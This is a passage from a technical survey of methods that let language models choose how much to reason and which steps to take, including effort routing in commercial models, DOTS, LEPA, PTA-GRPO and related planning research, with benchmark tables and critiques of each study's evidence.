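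### Reasoning effort in commercial models

In their 2024 paper, Parekh and colleagues complained that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, reasoned at length even about simple questions. Providers have since made the amount of reasoning depend on the question. This choice is narrower than DyPlan's because it determines how much the model reasons but not which steps it takes.

OpenAI began with a separate router, as in Adaptive-RAG. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that picks between a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model for harder ones. The choice depends on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI trained the router on measured correctness, and also on which responses people preferred and when they switched models. DyPlan's labels depend only on correctness. Training on preferences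 is riskier because a person who doesn't know the answer may prefer a confident false one.

Fortune (2025) reported that many customers blamed GPT-5's router for a disappointing launch, and that many had assumed GPT-5 was a single model. Some were upset about losing older models they had grown attached to, so the complaints are weak evidence about how well the router chose models.

In November 2025, OpenAI moved some of the decision into the models, which is closer to DyPlan's design. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the Instant model decides when to think before responding and the Thinking model adjusts its time to each question, while a router still chooses between the two. As evidence for the Instant model's new ability, OpenAI cited significant improvements on AIME 2025 and Codeforces, which test competition maths and programming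 rather than factual recall. The new version also differed from the old one in other ways, which may explain some of the improvement. Search Engine Journal reported that the Thinking model took about half as long as its predecessor on the quickest ChatGPT tasks and about twice as long on the slowest. The model therefore varies its effort more, but these timings don't show whether it spends the extra time on the questions that need it.

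By late 2026, developers could set a general level of effort and let the model adjust it for each task. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models lists settings from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them, and says the models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks within each setting. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, don't accept "none". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, but it compares whole models, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from choosing effort for each question.

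Claude makes a similar choice for every request. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, it may answer a simple factual question without reasoning and reason at length about a multi-step maths problem. When it uses tools, it can decide again after each result. Developers can change how readily it reasons by choosing one of five effort levels or adding an instruction such as "Answer directly without deliberating."

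Anthropic's guide gives no accuracy figures for these choices. It advises developers who add such instructions to run a sample of their own requests with and without them, comparing how often the model reasons, how long it takes and how good the answers are. OpenAI's guide recommends its second-highest setting only when a developer's own tests show a clear benefit.

To test how well a model chooses when to reason, one could run it on the same factual questions in three ways: with reasoning every time, with none, and with the model free to decide. The test would need to count wrong answers and abstentions separately, because longer reasoning may not reduce factual errors. Effort settings alone are not enough to run this test on the newest models, because GPT-6.2 does not support "none" and no Claude effort level guarantees reasoning on every request.

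## Searching for the best sequence of reasoning actions

DyPlan picks a single strategy for each question, so it cannot break a question into parts, solve them in code and then check the result. *DOTS* chooses a short sequence of such actions for each question. Yue, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained its planner on sequences found by search. They had a model attempt each training question with every possible sequence and used the one that worked best as the training example.

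### The twelve sequences

A sequence takes one option from each of three layers:

1. Analysis: rewrite the question more clearly, decompose it into smaller questions, or skip this layer.
2. Solution: reason in words, as in chain of thought, or write a Python program and run it.
3. Verification: check the answer, or skip this layer.

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 sequences, the shortest of which use only words or only code. If a check finds a mistake, the model tries again with the wrong answer and the criticism in its prompt, until an answer passes or it runs out of attempts. The option to skip actions matters because, as Yue and colleagues noticed, too many slow the model down and sometimes lead to a wrong answer.

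An example from the DOTS paper shows why the choice between words and code matters. A book's pages, numbered 1 to 50, are renumbered in reverse order, and the question is how many keep the same last digit. GPT-4o reasoned in words, made an algebra mistake and answered 5. A much smaller model trained with DOTS wrote a program that checked every page and gave the correct answer, 0. No page keeps its last digit because its old and new numbers add up to 51, so one is even and the other odd. But code can do worse than words even on tasks that a program could solve, according to *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (2024).

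### Trying every sequence

As in DyPlan, the labels come from the solver's own attempts. For each training question, the search goes as follows:

1. The solver attempts the question four times with each of the twelve sequences.
2. A program ranks the sequences by success rate, puts the shorter one first in a tie, and keeps the best eight.
3. The solver makes four more attempts with each of the eight.
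4. The program ranks them again on all eight attempts and takes the top one.

That is 48 + 32 = 80 runs per question, compared with 96 if every sequence had eight attempts.

Yue and colleagues illustrate the search by asking how many whole numbers up to 200 are divisible by 15 but not by 4 or 7. The answer is 9. Here are invented results for six of the sequences.

| Sequence | First four attempts | Next four | Total right |
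|---|---|---|---|
| Code, verify | 4 | 4 | 8 of 8 |
| Decompose, code, verify | 4 | 4 | 8 of 8 |
| Words, verify | 4 | 2 | 6 of 8 |
| Code | 3 | 3 | 6 of 8 |
| Words | 2 | 2 | 4 of 8 |
| Rewrite, words | 0 | dropped | – |

Three sequences tie after the first round. In the second round, the sequence that reasons in words and then checks the answer does worse, which suggests that its perfect success rate in the first round was partly luck. The program then picks code with a check over the sequence that also decomposes the question, because code with a check is shorter. Code alone is even shorter, but the program doesn't pick it because it has a lower success rate, which matters more than length.

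Repeated attempts make these labels less dependent on lucky guesses than DyPlan's, which are based on the first strategy that succeeds. Luck can still affect the labels, because a sequence that works 70% of the time has about a one-in-four chance of getting at least seven of eight attempts right, and having twelve candidates makes it more likely that at least one gets a lucky score.

Yue and colleagues discard questions that every sequence solves and questions that none solves, because equal success rates give no basis for preferring one sequence. Length can't break the tie between reasoning in words alone and in code alone, since each counts as one action. GRPO likewise gets no training signal from a question when all its sampled answers earn the same reward. But the easy questions could have taught the planner to skip unnecessary actions, and the unsolved ones could have taught it to abstain,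 although DOTS has no action for abstaining. The search left between 1,624 and 2,140 training examples, depending on the solver.

### A separate planner or a solver that plans

In one version of DOTS, an external planner reads the question and writes the sequence, and a frozen solver carries it out. The planner is a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, and the solver is GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3 70B, both from 2024. Training changes only the planner's distribution, P(z | q), so this version, like Adaptive-RAG, works with commercial models.

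In the other version, Llama 3 8B itself learns to write the plan, the reasoning and the answer, so any improvement may come from better solving as well as better planning.

Both planners write a short justification before they name the sequence. GPT-4o wrote the justifications in the training examples after being given the winning sequence. One justification, for a modular arithmetic problem, is that a program can do the calculation reliably and the result is easy to check. These reasons are guesses, because the search records how often each sequence succeeds but not why. Removing the justifications still lowered average accuracy, from 66.5% to 60.8% with an external planner for GPT-4o-mini and from 35.5% to 33.4% with the self-planning solver. They may help because writing one makes the planner identify the type of problem before it chooses a sequence.

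### Results with a frozen solver

Most of the training questions came from MATH. Another 108 came from BIG-Bench Hard, and four each came from Game of 24, where the task is to make 24 from four numbers using arithmetic, and TheoremQA, whose questions require scientific and mathematical theorems. The self-refinement baseline writes code, checks its own answer and revises it. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

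| Solver and method | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard | Game of 24 | TheoremQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, chain of thought | 70.2 | 80.3 | 27.7 | 38.9 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, self-refinement | 73.7 | 74.8 | 68.7 | 34.6 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, DOTS | 75.4 | 84.2 | 65.2 | 41.4 | 66.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, chain of thought | 50.4 | 72.7 | 27.5 | 27.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, self-refinement | 55.9 | 71.4 | 68.3 | 30.8 | 56.6 |
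| Llama 3 70B, DOTS | 57.7 | 77.3 | 67.7 | 31.2 | 58.5 |

Game of 24 accounts for most of DOTS's lead over chain of thought. Without it, GPT-4o-mini would average 67.0% with DOTS and 63.1% with chain of thought, a gap of about 4 points instead of 12. Self-refinement scored highest on Game of 24 with both solvers. The planner chose code with a check for 98% of these questions with GPT-4o-mini and 94% with Llama, so its plan rarely varied between questions and was close to what self-refinement does every time.

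The search itself mattered. When Yue and colleagues trained the planner on randomly chosen sequences, GPT-4o-mini's average fell to 54.2%, the same as with chain of thought. Most of that drop also came from Game of 24.

Some of the remaining gain could come from choosing a method once per task. Averaged over the 27 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 80.0% when reasoning in words and 84.0% with DOTS. Using whichever of words or code did better on each task would have given 82.5%, more than half of the improvement. That choice relies on already knowing the results, but for many tasks a few trial questions would be enough to make it. On sorting words, for example, code scored 98% and reasoning in words scored 51%. Most of DOTS's further gain came from two tasks, naming shapes and closing brackets correctly. Yue and colleagues attribute the gain on brackets to the planner's requests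 for a check, but it would also be easy to require a check on every question in that task.

Using a single good sequence of actions for every question also came fairly close to DOTS. Across eight datasets, GPT-4o-mini averaged 68.9% when it always decomposed the question, wrote code and checked its answer, compared with 71.0% with DOTS. Llama 3 70B averaged 63.0% with the fixed sequence and 64.3% with DOTS.

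### Results with a self-planning solver

On the same four datasets as in the table, Llama 3 8B averaged 26.5% with chain of thought and 35.5% after DOTS training. Fine-tuning it on chains of thought written by GPT-4o, with no plans, gave an average of 32.1%. The paper lists this average as 33.6%, which doesn't match its four scores. DOTS's lead over the fine-tuned baseline was 8.7 points on BIG-Bench Hard and at most 3.4 on the others. Planning may not explain the whole difference, because DOTS learned from the solver's own solutions in words and code, while the baseline learned from GPT-4o's solutions in words.

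Yue and colleagues trained the model on two solutions to every question, one in words and one in code. It averaged 39.7% over eight datasets, compared with 44.3% for DOTS. They concluded that the model was choosing between the formats more or less at random, because its training had not shown when to use each.

They also tried asking the untrained model to choose its own actions. It averaged 37.3%, or 37.7% with a list of rules drawn from the search results. It often chose to decompose the question, which brought no significant benefit on tasks such as Game of 24. Neither system was fine-tuned, so the gap of about seven points between them and DOTS also reflects what DOTS learned about solving problems.

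### Questions about facts and passages

StrategyQA and DROP are the closest of the eight datasets to ordinary question answering, and DOTS did not train on either. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require unstated reasoning steps. DROP's questions are about a passage and often involve counting or arithmetic.

| Solver | StrategyQA, chain of thought | StrategyQA, DOTS | DROP, chain of thought | DROP, DOTS |
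|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.8 | 78.8 | 65.8 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.3 | 80.3 | 66.1 | 66.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, self-planning | 72.7 | 68.2 | 52.9 | 48.8 |

The only large gain is GPT-4o-mini's eight points on DROP, and planning can't explain it. The planner chose reasoning in words alone for 98.7% of those questions, which amounts to chain of thought. Differences in prompt wording are a more likely cause.

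The self-planning solver did worse than chain of thought on both datasets. Training mainly on maths may have weakened it, since the fine-tuned baseline without plans scored 49.0% on DROP, about the same as DOTS. But that baseline scored 71.8% on StrategyQA, so training alone doesn't explain the solver's lower score there.

None of the twelve sequences includes retrieval, so if the solver lacks a fact that a StrategyQA question depends on, a better sequence can't supply it. Yue and colleagues measured accuracy but not hallucination.

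### Cost

The self-planning solver wrote an average of 409 tokens per question, 55% more than the 264 for chain of thought but fewer than the 528 for self-refinement. With GPT-4o-mini as solver, the planner chose longer sequences for harder MATH problems, mostly by adding checks. But Yue and colleagues did not compare DOTS with a majority vote over several chains of thought, so it isn't clear that planning was the best use of the extra tokens. The search also requires 80 runs for each training question and must be repeated for each new solver.

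### Does a planner work with another solver?

DOTS's planners adapted to their solvers. On MATH, GPT-4o-mini was more accurate with words than with code, while Llama 3 70B was more accurate with code. The planner trained for GPT-4o-mini chose code for 19% of MATH problems, and the one trained for Llama chose it for 35%. Yue and colleagues did not test either planner with the other solver.

In *AdaReasoner*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a planner trained for one language model on another. Their planner is a small network that chooses an instruction, a number of steps and a temperature, which controls how random the output is. GPT-4o averaged 80.4% accuracy on four datasets with the planner trained for it. With the planner trained for Qwen2.5-72B, its accuracy fell to 72.3%, the same as with random choices. Compared with random choices, the Qwen2.5-72B planner raised GPT-4o's accuracy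 by 10 points on recognising metaphors but lowered it by 11 on maths.

Using choices made for another model did less harm in *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025), which fits training data to a model. For each maths problem, the method tests whether a worked example in words or in code helps the model more, and uses the result to choose which solutions to include. Qwen2.5-0.5B averaged 45.0% accuracy after training on its own selection, 44.6% with one made for a larger Qwen model and 44.1% with one made for Llama 3 8B. Training on both kinds of solution for every problem gave 43.8%, so the model's own selection added only 1.2 points and the Llama selection 0.3. When GPT-4o chose the format without testing the smaller model, accuracy fell to 40.3%.

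A planner trained with one model can work well with others when the right choice depends mainly on the problem. In *CodeSteer*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to guide GPT-4o between reasoning in words and writing code over several rounds, then used it with other models on five tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success on sudoku rose from 0% to 100%, as did Mistral Large's. Almost any capable model should be able to solve sudoku by writing a program, so the advice to use code doesn't need to be tailored to the model. But on the eight queens puzzle, Claude's success rose from 4% to 87% while Mistral's fell from 60% to 41%. The baseline prompt contained only the question, so always telling the model to write code might have produced some of the same gains.

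Good preliminary questions also seem to transfer between solvers. *Asking the Right Questions* (2026) reports that questions selected with one solver also helped weaker and stronger solvers on competition maths.

### Choosing actions for newer models

Reasoning models already write long solutions, so planning also includes deciding whether to use one. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Route to Reason*, trained a system to predict the accuracy and length of an answer for each combination of model and strategy, then pick the combination with the best trade-off between the two. The system averaged 82.5% accuracy on four datasets, compared with 80.0% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B alone, and used 60% fewer tokens. The improvement came mostly from general science questions. QwQ-32B alone was still better on olympiad problems, with 48.5% against 45.5%.

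AdaReasoner also helped reasoning models, but the gains varied by task. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it raised accuracy from chain of thought's 45.1% to 67.3% on metaphors, but only from 95.7% to 96.1% on maths. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, it raised accuracy from 84.0% to 86.5%. A fixed method that builds its own worked examples scored 86.8%, so adapting to each question had no clear advantage there.

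*Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) describes a system that selects a way of thinking at successive decision points during reasoning. The paper reports accuracy gains of over 3.5% with output 22% shorter. The system's actions are designed mainly for science and maths questions in English.

By late 2026, a model could also invent the sequences. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategist*, had GPT-6 write strategies as programs, test them on small Qwen3 models and store them for reuse. *Strategist* chose one strategy per task, not per question. Across 30 benchmarks, the strategies averaged 74.7% and cost 39% less than the baseline chosen on each benchmark's training questions, which averaged 74.0%. They gained four points on 2WikiMultihopQA but none on HotpotQA, where they cost 9% more.

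Strategist also shows how much scores from a search can overstate the real gain. The winning strategies beat the baseline by 4.3 points on the questions used to pick them, but by only 0.7 on new questions. Many of the strategies still worked when Lu and colleagues used them unchanged with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, although some of the lead on GPT-5 was due to baseline programs malfunctioning on that model.

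Training can also change which strategies a model prefers, without any separate planner. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after reinforcement learning on maths, using 16 answers from each version to each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three strategies, while the trained model used binary search all 16 times. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a strategy that the original model never used in its 16 answers to the same question. A planner fitted to the original model could therefore be out of date after such training.

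## Training a model to write an abstract plan before its solution

DOTS trains a planner to pick from twelve ready-made sequences of actions. A model can also learn to write, in its own words, an abstract plan that describes how to approach a type of problem without working through the specific question. In *Learning to Plan Before Answering*, Zhang, Sung and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to do this with a method called LEPA. The model writes its own example plans and learns from those that led it to correct answers.

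### How LEPA makes its training data

For each training question, LEPA goes through these steps:

1. The model writes a general plan.
2. It solves the problem with the plan in its prompt.
3. A program checks the answer. If it is right, the plan and solution go into the training set.
4. If it is wrong, the model looks at the plan, the failed solution and the correct answer, explains what went wrong and writes a new plan. It then returns to the second step.

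The model can rewrite the plan up to four times, for a total of five attempts. Fine-tuning on the collected plans and solutions then improves the model, and the process repeats with the improved version.

In one of the paper's examples, the model must find √(15 − 6√6) + √(15 + 6√6). Its first plan was to identify the type of expression and look for useful formulas. Following this plan, it simplified both roots to 3 + √6 and answered 6 + 2√6. In its reflection, it attributed the error to a lack of attention to signs. The new plan was to simplify each root separately, watch the signs, combine the terms and check the result. This time the model simplified the first root to 3 − √6 and correctly answered 6. The second plan is more useful than the first, but it would still suit many other problems with square roots.

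The prompts tell the model to keep detailed calculations and the correct answer out of its plans. A plan full of calculations would effectively be a solution, and little of it would apply to other problems. The model has just seen the correct answer, so if it included that answer in the new plan, the next solution could copy it and pass the check despite faulty reasoning. An earlier method, STaR, shows the model the correct answer and asks it to fix its solution directly. STaR's accuracy on MATH dropped sharply as training went on, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

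LEPA only instructs the model to follow this rule. No program checks the plans for leaked answers, and on a yes-or-no question even a small hint gives the answer away. A bad plan can also be accepted if the model happens to guess the right answer, and DyPlan's labels have the same problem.

### What LEPA gained

The table gives accuracy in per cent. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a short description, BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, and PIQA tests everyday physics. "Plan prompt" is the untrained model with an instruction to plan first. ReST and ReST-EM sample five solutions per question and train on the correct ones, without plans.

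| Method | BoolQ | HellaSwag | PIQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 77.3 | 60.8 | 67.0 | 19.5 |
| Plan prompt | 80.8 | 56.1 | 75.7 | 22.1 |
| STaR | 85.8 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 25.9 |
| ReST | 84.5 | 86.3 | 81.4 | 28.2 |
| ReST-EM | 86.3 | 86.4 | 83.5 | 27.2 |
| LEPA | 88.4 | 91.2 | 85.9 | 30.2 |

Asking the untrained model for a plan helped on three datasets but hurt on HellaSwag. LEPA also trailed the baselines on HellaSwag for roughly the first ten rounds of training but finished almost five points ahead, so the model had to learn to write plans that suit this task. But most of the improvement over the untrained model came from training on correct solutions, which the baselines also did. On BoolQ, ReST-EM, which doesn't use plans, scored 9.0 points higher than chain of thought, and LEPA scored another 2.1 points higher.

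Zhang and colleagues also trained versions of LEPA with a part removed:

| Dataset | LEPA | Without plans | Without reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 88.4 | 84.8 | 86.9 |
| PIQA | 85.9 | 84.5 | 84.8 |
| MATH | 30.2 | 24.3 | 28.8 |

Comparing with the version without plans overstates the value of planning, because in that version the model reflected on its solutions directly, as in STaR, and could adjust a solution to fit the known answer. The version without reflection is a cleaner test. It samples plans and solutions and keeps the successful ones, much as ReST and ReST-EM do with solutions alone. It beat the better of those two baselines by 0.6 points on BoolQ and MATH and by 1.3 on PIQA. Rewriting failed plans added another 1.1 to 1.5 points. Both effects are small, and on BoolQ and MATH the rewriting contributed more than the plans did.

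LEPA's answers are also longer, so Zhang and colleagues trained the model to use extra text in other ways on MATH. One version added filler tokens, another wrote a second solution when it judged the first to be wrong, and a third wrote long solutions.

| Method | Average tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReST | 478 | 28.2 |
| LEPA | 826 | 30.2 |
| Filler tokens | 869 | 28.3 |
| Second solution | 979 | 27.8 |
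| Long solutions | 1,410 | 25.4 |

Length alone therefore doesn't explain LEPA's gain. The researchers did not compare LEPA with a majority vote over several short solutions, which would have been a stronger baseline for the same amount of computation.

After training on MATH, LEPA also beat the best baseline on some other tests. It scored 38.9% against 35.8% on the maths questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder exam-style benchmark, but led by only 0.3 points on MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects. LEPA writes a plan for every question, however easy, and the researchers suggest that a later version should learn when to skip the plan.

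### The plan-centric loss

An earlier study, *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Qiu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tried to measure how much accuracy models lose by choosing the wrong steps. It separated "arranging" (deciding what each step should do) from "executing" (doing the calculation). Llama 2 7B did 85.5% of single calculations correctly, which would allow at most 58.3% accuracy on GSM8K because most problems need several calculations. The model's actual accuracy was 26.8%, and it rose to 52.4% when GPT-4 supplied the plans.

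They concluded that arranging was the main weakness. With PEARL and Self-Discover, by contrast, most errors came from carrying out a sound plan, but those systems used stronger models and often harder questions. The gap was also much smaller for the strong models in this study. Qwen1.5-72B scored 86.1%, and its arithmetic errors alone would have limited it to 90.5%. GPT-4's plans may also have corrected misreadings of the problem, which would make arranging look like a bigger weakness than it is.

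To improve arranging, the researchers fine-tuned models with the loss

L_all = L_plan + L_ans

GPT-4 wrote the maths plans, with instructions to leave out calculations. In the notation used earlier, L_plan is −log P(z | q), summed over the training questions, and L_ans is −log P(r, a | q). Ordinary fine-tuning on chains of thought uses only L_ans. Because L_ans does not include the plan z, the model is trained to write plans and solutions as separate tasks. At test time, it writes a plan and then receives it in a second prompt, although it was never trained to solve a problem from a plan. LEPA does train the model to do this.

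The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in per cent. The last column gives the accuracy of the model trained with both terms when it answers without a plan.

| Model | No fine-tuning | L_ans only | L_plan only | Both | Both, no plan at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.7 | 28.7 | 31.0 | 31.3 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.0 | 72.3 | 76.9 | 77.0 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 83.9 | 81.1 | 83.2 | 82.1 | 80.1 |

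Adding L_plan improved scores by 1.1 to 4.7 points over ordinary fine-tuning. But Llama 3 and Qwen2 did best without fine-tuning, so for them L_plan only reduced the harm from fine-tuning. Qiu and colleagues suspect that both models had already seen similar data in their original training. They did not report how the models did without fine-tuning when asked to write their own plans first.

The method was more useful for choosing software tools, a task the models had learned less well. On ToolBench, F1 for the chosen tools and their inputs was 3.3 to 6.2 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, and all three models scored far higher than they had before fine-tuning.

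### Rewarding the plan as well as the answer

Reinforcement learning that scores only the answer can reinforce a bad plan when the answer happens to be right. In *Plan Then Action*, Dou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduce PTA-GRPO, which gives the plan its own reward. They first fine-tune the model on 10,000 problems with plans that Qwen3-235B wrote by summarising existing solutions, then train it with reinforcement learning on 60,000 maths problems.

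For each problem, the model writes four plans and then three solutions from each plan. The score s of a plan is the share of its three solutions that reach the right answer. The method converts the four scores into rewards that add up to 1:

reward of plan i = exp(s_i / τ) / [exp(s_1 / τ) + … + exp(s_4 / τ)]

A smaller τ gives the best plan a larger share. Each solution then gets a reward of 1 if its answer is right, plus half its plan's reward, plus a reward for correct format and brevity.

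Suppose plan A leads to three right answers, plan B to two, plan C to one and plan D to none. With τ = 1, the plans' rewards are 0.38, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.14. Leaving aside format and brevity, the total reward for a right answer is 1.19 with plan A and 1.10 with plan C. For a wrong answer, it is 0.14 with plan B and 0.07 with plan D. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so the model learns mainly to get the answer right but also to prefer reliable plans.

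Three solutions give only a rough estimate of a plan's quality. A plan that works half the time will still score 0 or 1 a quarter of the time. The reward also doesn't stop the model from putting calculations, or even the answer, into its plan, so the model learns to keep plans abstract only from the fine-tuning examples.

The solutions used to test a plan also serve as ordinary training attempts, so PTA-GRPO needs no more attempts than GRPO. On Qwen2.5-7B, training took 44.9 hours, compared with 44.7 for GRPO. The table gives average accuracy on four maths tests, in per cent.

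| Model | Before training | GRPO | PTA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.8 | 36.6 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2 | 54.8 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.2 | 78.6 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.2 | 83.1 | 85.0 |

The plan reward accounts for the gain on Qwen2.5-7B. Without it, the model still learned from example plans and wrote a plan for every problem, but it averaged 54.6%, about the same as GRPO. The gains were smaller on the two Qwen3 models, partly because they had less room to improve. They also trained for only 150 and 50 steps, compared with 350 for the other two models.

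### Other ways to score a plan

PTA-GRPO compares plans only with each other, so four useless plans still share a reward of 1. TraceLift instead measures whether the planner's text is better than no text. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) run a frozen solver several times with the text and subtract its success rate without the text from its success rate with it. If the solver succeeds 75% of the time with the text and 25% without it, this "uplift" is 0.5. TraceLift multiplies the uplift by a quality score from another model and averages the result with the ordinary reward for a right answer.

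Multiplying the quality score by the uplift works badly when the text does harm, because the uplift is then negative and better-reasoned text gets a lower reward. TraceLift still beat training on right answers alone with all three models tested, by 0.8 to 4.5 points on maths and 2.0 to 2.6 on code. The planner may write out full calculations, so this result supports rewarding useful reasoning in general rather than abstract plans in particular.

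A reference plan makes a model's plan simpler to score. *PEARL: Plan Exploration and Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Multihop Tool Use* (2026), unrelated to the 2023 system of the same name, describes a reward for each planned tool that matches the reference. But such a reward can penalise a different plan that would work equally well.

*Plan Before Search* (Qian, Liang et al., 2026) tested a plan reward on question answering. Its system, PL-Search, lists sub-questions before it retrieves anything, then reasons and searches for each one in turn. The reward is the average word overlap (F1) between each planned sub-question and the reasoning at the matching step, and any average above 0.25 earns the full reward. It applies only when the final answer shares no words with the reference answer. When the researchers removed the 0.25 threshold and rewarded overlap directly, the model began to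 copy its plan word for word into its reasoning, and training collapsed after about 90 steps.

This reward encourages the model to follow its plan, whether or not the plan is good. A model that works through irrelevant sub-questions would receive the full reward if they were in its plan. Even so, removing the reward lowered average exact match on four multi-hop datasets by 1.7 points for the base version of Qwen2.5-3B and 2.5 points for the instruction-tuned version. *D²Plan* (2026), another system for multi-hop retrieval, has separate rewards for the initial plan and for later changes to it.

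The reward alone taught only a few models to plan. Of the rest, some produced too little variety to discover good plans, some became unstable, and some had not yet learned to condense the passages they retrieved. Before reinforcement learning, Qian and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the other models on 4,500 successful attempts by one small model that had learned to plan. These models scored an average of 1.4 points higher than models fine-tuned on examples from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. Experiments with long documents have shown that planning can also emerge without any plan reward.

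### Plans as hidden codes

Chen and Niu designed iCLP to avoid the mistakes of detail in written plans. It replaces each plan with six codes from a learned set of 2,048. DeepSeek-V3 builds the training data by splitting correct solutions into steps and summarising the plan behind each step. A separate network learns to compress each summary into six codes from which a decoder can reconstruct it. The codes become new tokens in the solver's vocabulary, and fine-tuning teaches the solver to write six codes before each step of ordinary reasoning.

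The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. CodeContests is a set of competitive programming problems.

| Training | MATH | GSM8K | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 85.4 | 15.8 |
| Written plans | 57.4 | 87.3 | 19.4 |
| iCLP | 74.3 | 90.1 | 26.7 |
| GRPO | 83.7 | 91.7 | 19.2 |

Hidden codes did much better than written plans, though GRPO did even better on maths. The comparison lacks a model fine-tuned on the same solutions without plans. iCLP's training data includes up to 20 different solutions per problem, which may account for some of its gain.

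The codes save less text than Chen and Niu suggest. They claim an average saving of 10% over chain of thought, but on MATH, iCLP used 13% more tokens with the smallest model and 22% more with the 7-billion-parameter one. On TheoremQA, it used 20% and 7% fewer, respectively. Hidden codes are also harder to check than a written plan, because a program has to decode the six codes before it can search them for names that are missing from the source.

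### Planning one step at a time

iCLP writes new codes before each step, so its later plans can respond to earlier results. Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026), in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, do the same with written descriptions. They argue that a plan fixed at the start assumes that every step will succeed, so one early failure can spoil the rest. Their system, MLR, alternates between two levels. A planner names the kind of step, such as calculation or verification, and a goal of at most 30 words. The solver then writes the details, and a small model summarises them for the planner.

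In one example, the problem is to find the angle between the lines 2x = 3y = −z and 6x = −y = −4z. The planner's first goal is to identify the principle to use, and its second is to find the direction of the first line. The solver finds (3, 2, −6) and then, for the third goal, finds the second line's direction, (2, −12, −3). The planner's next goal is to compute the dot product, which is 6 − 24 + 18 = 0, so the angle is 90 degrees. Two more steps check and state the answer.

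The researchers fine-tuned the solver and planner on about 80,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, then trained them on preferences between alternative steps. For each pair of candidates for the same step, they used eight continuations to estimate each candidate's chance of leading to the right answer. They kept the pair only if one candidate made success about 1.5 times as likely as the other. PTA-GRPO evaluates a whole plan in a similar way, while MLR compares individual steps and can therefore reward a good step in a solution that later fails.

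To test fixed plans, Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Plan-and-Solve on the same number of solutions as MLR. MLR, also using only fine-tuning, had an average score 3.4 to 4.0 points higher with all three models. This is weak evidence against fixed plans because the systems differed in other ways. The Plan-and-Solve examples came from DeepSeek-V3.2, while MLR's came from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers also retrained MLR's entire solver but trained only small add-on modules for Plan-and-Solve.

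The planner helped both during training and at test time on AIME24, a maths competition. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 24.0% when it trained on preferences between steps without any planner. A model trained as part of MLR scored 27.1% when the solver had to write its own step descriptions, and 31.2% with the planner switched on. But planning step by step also introduced errors, as the planner sometimes set the same goal twice, failed to mark a step as finished, or continued with an approach that had already failed.

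### How much of this applies to question answering

Most of these experiments tested maths:

| Method | Maths | Question answering | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEPA | MATH | BoolQ, and multiple-choice tests of common sense and general knowledge | – |
| Plan-centric fine-tuning | GSM8K | – | Tool use |
| PTA-GRPO | Four tests | – | Science and general questions with images |
| TraceLift | Four tests | – | Code |
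| PL-Search | – | Three single-hop and four multi-hop datasets | – |
| iCLP | Four tests | – | Code |
| MLR | Two tests | Multiple-choice science | Logic |

Only PL-Search tests plans on questions that require the model to find and combine facts. Its plans name the people and things that the question is about, because an abstract plan such as "identify the person, then find the date" contains little that a search engine can use.

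Maths suits abstract plans better. A maths problem usually states the facts it needs, and the same method often works for many problems.

None of the studies counted false statements and abstentions separately. Their answer rewards and data filters also count "I don't know" as a failure, so the model gains nothing by abstaining and may gain by guessing.

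## Reinforcement learning that produces planning on long documents

PL-Search gets a reward for following its plan, but planning can also emerge when the reward depends only on the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found this in *LoongRL*, where they trained two Qwen2.5 models at Microsoft Research Asia to answer questions about long documents. The training included no example plans and no reward for planning, but it did include unusually hard questions, called KeyChain, and the models began to work out what they needed before looking for facts. Because the prompt includes the documents, these models can use them when planning, whereas PEARL's planner saw only the question.

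### A question at the end of a chain

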